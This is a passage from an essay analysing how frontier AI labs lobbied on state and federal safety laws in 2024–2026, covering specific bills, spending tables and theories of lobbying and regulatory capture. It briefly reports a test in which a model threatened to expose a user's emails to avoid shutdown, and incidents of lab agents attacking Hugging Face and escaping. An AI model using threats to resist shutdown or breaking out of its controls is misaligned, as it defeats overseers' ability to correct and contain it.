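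Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk, who by then owned xAI, said the decision was tough but California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

### The attempt to stop the states

After the veto, much of the argument moved to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A company that wants one rule for the whole country can ask Congress to preempt state laws with a strong federal standard, with a weak one, or without any standard, which would remove regulation.

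OpenAI's first detailed proposal was close to that. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in March that the company had suggested giving labs liability protection and an exemption from state rules on frontier models if they voluntarily let the federal AI Safety Institute review their models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented the exemption as part of the incentive to participate. The proposal would have given OpenAI legal protection for working with the institute, which it already did. Google asked the same month for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

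In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no federal safety standard to replace state rules. Amodei attacked the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June, while the Senate was considering it, and proposed a national transparency rule instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the user called off a plan to shut it down. He also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies, although no law required them to.

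The essay therefore asked for little beyond what Anthropic was already doing. Taking that position in public was still risky, because the White House and much of the industry wanted the moratorium. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for companies including Google and Meta were urging senators to keep it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

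President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a Colorado law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Musk could oppose Colorado's law and still favour a bill like SB 1047, because the Colorado law was not about extinction. But xAI's best-documented action on state regulation in 2026 was its attempt to have that law struck down.

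### Three state laws built on disclosure

During the debate in Washington, Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not limit what they may build. An earlier version would eventually have required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement in September 2025.

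Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days after that change and a few days before the final vote. It acknowledged that the bill would mostly require what it and other leading labs already did. The law still has some force, because a lab under competitive pressure can no longer stop publishing altogether, and it can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the lab can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. SB 53 was already in effect when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, and the law does not prevent such a change.

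While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI (2025) argued in an August 2025 letter that California's rules would work best if they complemented federal and international ones. It pointed out that it had agreed to sign the EU's code and to let federal officials test its models for national security risks. In effect, it wanted California to rely on commitments it had already made elsewhere. After Newsom signed the bill in September, the company said it was pleased that California had opened a path to harmonisation with the federal government. Rep. Matsui's office (2025) quoted that remark, along with Anthropic's endorsement and supportive words from Meta, as proof that the leading companies accepted the law.

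In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and said its fines could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that he had written it to exclude those companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53 by removing the prohibition and cutting the largest fines. Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed the law.

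In Illinois, OpenAI supported one bill to limit AI developers' liability and another to increase oversight of them. The first, SB 3444, would have limited when people could sue developers over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a company would have qualified for protection if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI already published such reports, so the bill offered it protection for very little new work. The second bill, SB 315, became law. It added independent audits to the kind of disclosure that California and New York required.

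Lehane's later lists of state safety laws that OpenAI has supported include SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but not SB 3444. The lists do not separate bills OpenAI helped to pass from those it praised afterwards, and the August letter suggests that SB 53 is closer to the second group.

Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass all three laws. The claim is strongest for SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before the vote. It is weaker for the RAISE Act, because Anthropic's best-known comment on the bill before it reached the governor was Clark's criticism.

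### The accusation that Anthropic weakened bills in private

In a 2025 essay, "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin accused the company of lobbying to block or weaken safety rules while publicly presenting itself as a supporter of regulation.

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, and the bill's later text included much of what it wanted. Gounardes's reply to Clark's remarks about the RAISE Act casts doubt on Clark's point about small companies, because the bill applied only to developers that spent heavily on computing power. This part of the evidence is public, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic said one thing in public and another in private.

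Claims about private meetings with officials are harder to assess because they depend on the word of people who were present or who heard about the meetings from others. Lobbyists must name the bills they worked on in federal disclosure forms, but they don't have to say which side they took. The evidence about OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels is stronger because journalists obtained the company's own paper.

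Anthropic responds that it was trying to improve these bills. It said its SB 1047 amendments would keep the incentive for safety while removing rules that might prove useless, then told Newsom that the amended bill was probably worth having. Amodei adds that transparency laws and chip export controls were "not enough" but had seemed to be all that was possible.

Both accounts fit the SB 1047 letters. Anthropic weakened the bill, but it also did more to support the weakened version than OpenAI, Google or Meta, which wanted no bill. Newsom's veto leaves open which mattered more. A defender of Anthropic would point out that the veto suggests the original bill had even less chance of becoming law, but it also means that California gave up the stronger enforcement without getting a law.

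### The proposals of summer 2026

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The company asked Congress to adopt the features shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt the states, an approach OpenAI called reverse federalism. Labs would undergo annual independent audits, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release.

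Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She noted that the evaluator could not block a release and that a lab could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would not delay anyone. She also warned that if Congress acted on preemption first, the state laws would be gone before the federal system worked. Congress can preempt state laws with one sentence of legislation, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

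OpenAI had already volunteered for federal testing, so making it compulsory would mainly affect its competitors. The audits would require more of OpenAI, but Khan observed that they would check whether a lab followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework was good. On liability, the blueprint opposed a blanket safe harbour for severe harms. This position was less protective of labs than the one OpenAI had taken in Illinois two months earlier, but the blueprint stated it only as a principle and left the details to Congress.

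Eight days later Anthropic asked for much more. Amodei based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four dangers and guard against political favouritism, which Anthropic had reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon.

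This went well beyond Anthropic's practice, because the company still made the final decision about its own releases. It also reversed Anthropic's 2024 position on SB 1047, when the company objected to enforcement before a harm occurred. Now it wanted officials to be able to act before a dangerous model reached anyone. Amodei attributed the change to better evidence, particularly the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding security flaws. According to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026), Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks.

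In July, Google DeepMind's Hassabis proposed a plan that fell between the two. Axios compared it to FINRA, the body that American stockbrokers fund to police themselves under federal supervision. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first, requiring nothing of labs beyond what they were already doing, but might later become a condition of selling a model.

The timing of these proposals makes them harder to interpret. By mid-July, the US government had restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice that summer, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, without a settled procedure. The labs' alternative to a statute was therefore more improvised orders, rather than freedom from regulation. A statute with deadlines and a right of appeal could suit them better than such orders, even if it was stricter than the old arrangement.

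### OpenAI's reversal on state bills

In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) still argued for limiting what states could do. Lehane warned of "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules, and said states should not have to carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

Within two months, Lehane had changed his position. On 9 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI had paused some of its training, he called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, even if this held back progress in capabilities. Until Congress acted, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum". In 2024, OpenAI had argued that a state law should be rejected partly because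 Congress should take the lead.

He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills that had already passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision. He admitted that the company had not endorsed some of them in the past, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's support might have discouraged a veto, but for at least some of the bills it came too late to influence legislators' votes.

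As Lehane described them, the bills would not require much of frontier labs. SB 813 would let California designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. AB 1864 would make it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help, but the work of screening orders would fall to companies that synthesise DNA. Only SB 1119 would impose substantial new duties on products like OpenAI's, by requiring age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children. ChatGPT already had some of these protections.

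The national rules that Lehane called for would require more of OpenAI, particularly that it monitor models for misaligned behaviour during development. He also wanted labs to promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. OpenAI was starting to build such monitoring and reporting, so here too the proposed law would partly follow its practice. But the law would make monitoring and reporting compulsory, whereas OpenAI could drop an internal programme.

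A few days earlier, the legislators behind the three state laws had called on every frontier lab to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). No bill contained such a measure. The legislators did not see it as a replacement for law, but they thought AI was advancing faster than governments could act. Their view is awkward for anyone who believes a lab need only lobby, because these were the people the labs had been lobbying.

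### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. For three years, or longer if Congress extended the ban, it would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI models. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with a narrower clause preempting state law.

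The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year; report on risks from internal use |
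| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Admit a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

The auditor checks whether a lab has followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weaker than a fixed limit on risk, because a verifier who expected enormous benefits could accept a considerable chance of disaster.

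A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident such as a loss of control or the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the incident created an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The 72-hour deadline would run from when the developer had good reason to believe an incident had happened. A lab that took a week to notice that its agents had escaped could comply by reporting the escape ten days after it happened.

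The bill's strongest power, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development, release or use inside the lab after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Amodei's June proposal would have required more models to pass a test, because the requirement did not depend on an emergency, but it covered only deployment. The bill could also have applied to accidents inside a lab, like those of 2026, if officials had learned of the danger in time.

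Breaking the disclosure and audit rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation. If a lab gained $2 billion by skipping a safety delay, one such violation would have to last 2,000 days for the fines to cancel the gain, even if the regulator was certain to catch it. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, which would shorten that to 200 days. These fines are small compared with the sums that labs compete for, but courts could also order a lab to comply, and wilfully defying an emergency order would be a crime.

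The bill's coverage could also shrink. Officials may issue regulations that raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the bill doesn't let them lower those thresholds. If better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. It was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules for businesses that use AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

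Most groups that commented were more enthusiastic. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, also praised it but asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Under the bill, labs would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and verifiers could not begin work until an official had licensed them. Khan had raised the same problem about OpenAI's blueprint.

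Trahan's office quoted no AI lab in that list. OpenAI's most favourable comment came eight days before the bill's introduction, when Lehane called the work on the June draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. In September he said he expected OpenAI to support federal legislation that materially raised safety standards and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but he did not name H.R. 9925. TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, similarly called the June proposal "a constructive starting point".

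The bill had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but it moved slowly. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, which gave Trahan less reason to compromise.

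On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a *Politico* report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. At the end of November she had not published the full text. Any bill not passed before the old Congress ends in early January must start again in the new one.

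The new version is closer to Anthropic's stated position than to OpenAI's. Anthropic had opposed federal preemption unless a rigorous law came with it, and a federal floor leaves existing state protections in place. OpenAI had wanted one national standard since 2025. Under a floor, California could still impose a stricter audit than Congress did, and OpenAI would have to meet both, although Lehane said in September that harmonising state laws need not mean freezing them.

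The wider industry continued to ask for uniform rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said a harmonised national approach was what mattered. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to blocking state regulation even temporarily, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

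## How a lab's lobbying changes what becomes law

Lobbying for regulation does good only if it makes a good rule more likely. The labs' own record cannot show whether it does, because nobody knows how a vote would have gone without a company's letter. Research on lobbying in other industries is more useful, and it suggests that a firm can shape a bill's wording much more easily than it can get a bill passed.

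### What lobbyists give legislators

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if their job were to change minds. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff offered an explanation in "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006). A legislator cares about more issues than her staff have time for. A lobbyist who brings technical analysis, draft text and a count of likely votes doesn't change her preferences, but lets her do more with the same staff on an issue she already cares about.

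Suppose a congresswoman wants independent audits of frontier labs, but her only technology aide also handles health and transport. The bill needs a computing-power threshold that exempts universities, a workable definition of a safety incident, and an answer to the claim that audits would leak trade secrets. A lab's policy staff could supply all of that within days. The same help would be useless to a colleague who opposes audits, because he doesn't want to work on them.

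This theory holds that a lab needs allies already in office, and that helping them gives it influence over a bill's details. Whoever drafts the definition of a "large developer" partly decides which companies the law covers. SB 1047 fits the theory, since lawmakers adopted much of what Anthropic asked for and the bill still failed.

A public endorsement can influence legislators who are not yet allies. When opponents claim that a bill would destroy the industry, its sponsor can name a company in that industry that is willing to operate under it. Election spending instead works by changing who holds office or what incumbents fear.

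### When a firm's support is convincing

Legislators may believe a company that asks for limits on itself even if they would discount the same request from a campaigner. The political scientist Randall Calvert set out the logic in "The Value of Biased Information" (1985). In his model, a decision-maker choosing between two options consults an adviser who has seen more evidence. The decision-maker can rationally prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one, because a recommendation against the adviser's known bias is strong evidence for the recommended option.

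Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that frontier AI needs a strict new rule. A campaign group would back the rule 95 percent of the time if it was needed and 80 percent of the time if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the group's support raises her estimate only to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80) = 34 percent.

A lab that would lose money under the rule backs it 40 percent of the time if the rule is needed and 5 percent of the time if it is not. That lab's support raises her estimate of the chance that the rule is needed to 77 percent. Its opposition would lower the estimate only to 21 percent, because she expected a firm with money at stake to object.

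The advantage mostly disappears if the rule also profits the firm. If the rule would hurt the lab's rivals more than the lab itself, the lab might back it 90 percent of the time when the rule is needed and 70 percent of the time when it is not. The lab's support then raises her estimate to 36 percent, hardly more than the campaigners' support did. Suspicion alone can greatly weaken the effect of the lab's support. If she thinks the lab is equally likely to gain or lose from the rule, its support raises her estimate only to 43 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show why a lab's opponents have good reason to question its motives even without proof.

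Legislators also learn less from a lab's endorsement when the law would require little change from the lab. Anthropic acknowledged that SB 53 mostly required what the company already did, so its support was weak evidence that the law was needed. The endorsement was better evidence that a lab could afford to comply, which matters to legislators who worry about driving companies out of the state.

### What studies of lobbying have found

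In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists tested money's influence on policy. They randomly selected 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 people involved, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. Policy had not changed on about 60 percent of the issues after four years. The side with more money to spend on lobbying or campaigns won only about half the time, while the side with more high-level government officials as allies won nearly four-fifths of the time.

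Baumgartner and his colleagues did not conclude that money is powerless, because wealthy interests had already shaped, over many years, the policies that their opponents now had to change. Rich and poor groups were also often on the same side, which weakens any link between a side's wealth and its success. The advantage of the status quo is more discouraging for a worried lab, because a new federal safety law requires Congress to act, while the law's opponents need only delay it.

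The same advantage sometimes helps safety advocates. When Amodei opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, he was defending a power to regulate that the states already had. But the vote was 99–1, so one company's support probably did not decide the result.

Karam Kang's "Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector" (2016) estimates how lobbying spending affects whether a policy becomes law. Kang collected data on federal energy legislation from 2007 and 2008 and the energy industry's lobbying on it, then fitted a model in which firms choose how much to spend for or against each policy. Spending had a statistically significant but very small effect, yet its average return was more than 130 percent.

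The two results are compatible because some policies are worth so much to energy companies that heavy lobbying can be profitable even when it changes few outcomes. If a provision is worth $500 million to a firm, and $1 million of lobbying raises the provision's chance of passing by 0.46 percentage points, the firm's expected gain is $2.3 million, a 130 percent return. This is no reassurance to a lab that lobbies to reduce the risk of extinction, because the lab needs the law to pass.

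After Congress passes a law, agencies often fill in the details, and companies can try to influence those agencies with technical information. Anyone can submit written comments on a proposed federal regulation. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand.

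Tran and colleagues found that universities' comments to regulators cited 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of equal length, and civil society groups' comments cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. These findings suggest that companies are not overwhelming regulators with research. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as their members did, so companies may leave the formal argument to them.

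These numbers measure the evidence commenters supplied, not its effect on the rules. A lab's most valuable information is often an unpublished test result, which would not appear as a citation and which the lab may share in a private meeting. The business group also includes many companies that build no frontier models. Still, the study weakens the idea that regulators must rely on the industry for published evidence. An agency's response to a comment doesn't prove influence either. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

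### What the companies spend in Washington

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter. But over the first nine months of the year, Meta, which has opposed state safety bills, spent more than the three combined.

| Federal lobbying, 2026 ($ million) | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
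|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

Rounding explains the small discrepancy in OpenAI's total. The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), except for Nvidia's, which comes from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group. The second-quarter figures for Meta and OpenAI come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Anthropic's is derived from the half-year total in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The other third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5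 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), as does the growth rate from which Nvidia's second-quarter figure is derived.

Google spent $3.6 million on lobbying in the second quarter and Microsoft spent $2.7 million, according to Axios. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of strict AI rules, first passed $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, when it spent $1.3 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Part of that went to lobbying on cryptocurrency, tax and other subjects. Lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, so any one lab pays for a small part of the total.

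Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. That total is higher than the $5.8 million in the table, which Infobae attributes to differences in accounting methods.

These totals don't show which side a company took, because the filings report money spent to pass an audit requirement the same way as money spent to defeat it.

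The totals also cover much besides safety. In the third quarter, Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, chip exports and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's topics ranged from copyright to antitrust protection for labs that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Some of the increase was probably defensive, since Anthropic had to negotiate the return of the models that the government restricted in June. Only part of the $5.6 million that Anthropic reported in its federal filings, and perhaps a small part, therefore went to promoting safety rules.

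### Election spending in 2026

Campaign money shows more clearly who was on which side. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, backed candidates who wanted light federal regulation in place of differing state laws. Public First Action and its allied super PACs backed candidates who wanted stricter oversight.

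Andreessen Horowitz helped found the super PAC network Leading the Future. Its donors included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave with his wife, Anna. The network raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta ran its own committees for state elections and planned to put $65 million into two of them.

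After the November elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compared the two networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Spending per candidate backed | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

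Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First won 59 percent, but the difference is weak evidence of their relative influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If such candidates win 95 percent of the time anyway, a committee that supports 48 of them can expect about 46 to win even if its support has no effect.

Contested races are more informative. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million, nearly twice as much, to support him, but many things besides AI affect a primary. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won her primary in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. The close result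 makes it more plausible that the money mattered, but doesn't prove it.

Leading the Future may also have lost some support because of its attack on Bores. Brockman had already given it $25 million that year, but he backed out of a plan to give the same amount again after OpenAI employees objected strongly. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October. A lab's staff can therefore influence its leaders' political spending, even when the money does not come from the company.

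Both networks largely stayed out of direct contests in the general election. But a committee closely linked to Leading the Future spent heavily on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. NDTV Profit puts the spending on her at more than $4.1 million, while Miller and colleagues put it at $4.8 million. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, most of the competitive candidates the network backed lost.

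Helping a candidate win does not guarantee his support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Scott Wiener's win may have been Public First's most useful, because he wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and is the kind of ally whose work a lobbyist can subsidise. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won with Public First's help. But neither can pass a federal law alone. According to Lau and colleagues' 1 December count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most contested bills need to overcome a filibuster. Trump can also veto what passes.

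Leading the Future's money could also influence legislators who never face its advertisements. Sacha Haworth, head of the Tech Oversight Project, argued that the network wanted to frighten politicians away from regulating AI at all. If it succeeded, legislators would introduce fewer AI bills, an effect that election results would not show. Voters may have had more influence in the opposite direction, since two-thirds said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective expected members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's spending.

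### How much influence would match restraint

In the earlier examples, one firm's restraint removed 0.08 percentage points of risk, and a strong rule with 80 percent coverage removed 0.64. If lobbying raises the probability of that rule by p, it removes 0.64p points in expectation. It matches restraint when

0.64p = 0.08, or p = 0.125.

So the firm's lobbying alone must raise the chance of the rule by 12.5 percentage points to do as much good as its restraint. This is higher than the 3 points in the opening comparison because the firm here keeps 40 percent of its output and makes it safely.

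The threshold depends on how much restraint achieves and how much of the industry the rule would cover:

| Risk removed by restraint alone | 60% coverage | 80% coverage | 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 points (rivals replace all the lost output) | 16.7 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.155 points (rivals replace half) | 32.3 | 24.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.20 points (the firm loses no output) | 41.7 | 31.3 | 25.0 |

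The entries are the percentage points that lobbying must add to the rule's chance of passing. A popular bill may already have a good chance, so only the increase counts as the lab's effect. If a bill has a 60 percent chance without the lab's endorsement and 62 percent with it, the endorsement removes about 0.013 percentage points of risk, a sixth of what restraint achieves.

It is uncertain whether a lab could add 12.5 points. Kang's results make it doubtful that ordinary lobbying money would, and Baumgartner's give little reason to expect that outspending opponents would. But a leading lab that publicly asks for a rule against its own interest provides something that an energy company's lobbying budget does not, and neither study measured the effect of such a request. The effect would probably be greatest when a bill has committed sponsors and is a few votes short, and very small when the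 bill has no prospect of a vote.

The calculation also assumes a strong law. If a disclosure law such as SB 53 removed only 0.10 points of risk, lobbying would have to raise its chance of passing by 80 points to match restraint. If the law removed less than 0.08 points, lobbying could not match restraint even by raising that chance from zero to 100%. Delay also increases what lobbying must achieve. If the danger is spread evenly over ten years and the strong law takes two years to come into force, the law removes 0.51 points of risk instead of 0.64, and the lab must raise its chance of passing by nearly 16 points.

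A lab that lobbies against good rules can do harm on the same scale. If it adopts the precaution but lowers the strong rule's chance of becoming law by 12.5 percentage points, it cancels the benefit of its own restraint.

This matters only if the lab cannot both lobby and restrain itself. Suppose the strong rule has no chance of passing without the lab's lobbying and a 12.5 percent chance with it. Lobbying alone and restraint alone would each remove an expected 0.08 points. A lab that does both removes 0.64 points if the rule passes and 0.08 if it fails, which averages 0.15. That is slightly less than the sum of the two, 0.16, because if the rule passes, the lab has to take the precaution anyway.

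A lab can usually afford both to lobby and to restrain itself. Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 and its $20 million pledge to Public First together equal about 0.04 percent of the $65 billion in annualised revenue reported for July. The two could conflict if restraint made a lab fall behind the frontier and legislators stopped consulting it. The lab would then have to weigh the influence it expected to lose against the risk its restraint would remove. But restraint could also make the lab more persuasive, since a company that already accepts the limits a rule would impose is harder to accuse of wanting the rule only for show.

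## How self-interest shapes the rules a lab supports

A lab that accepts a rule's limits in advance is more convincing, but legislators still have to guess how much the rule would benefit it. A safety law can burden rivals, keep new companies out or prevent a stricter law. A lab that sincerely fears extinction will still find some rules more convenient than others, and may not notice how much this influences its judgement.

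### How a firm profits from regulation

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interest of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article. Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the board that regulated American airlines, which had not allowed any new major carrier to start up since 1938.

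Stigler argued that firms have more reason to organise than the public does. Suppose a rule earns one firm an extra $100 million a year and costs each of 100 million customers $2. The customers together lose twice what the firm gains, but none of them loses enough to justify hiring a lobbyist.

Stigler overstated his claim, according to a critique in ProMarket, the Stigler Center's own publication. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule that improves health or safety can also weaken competition and help the biggest firms. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

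*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a firm can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs, if its competitors' costs rise more. Suppose a lab makes a product for $6 and sells 100 units at $10, the lowest price its less efficient rivals can charge. It earns $400. A new rule adds $1 to the lab's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals', so the market price rises to $13 and the lab's margin grows from $4 to $6. Even if the higher price reduces its sales by a fifth, the lab now earns $480. It can therefore truthfully tell legislators that the rule raises its costs, even though the rule also increases its profit.

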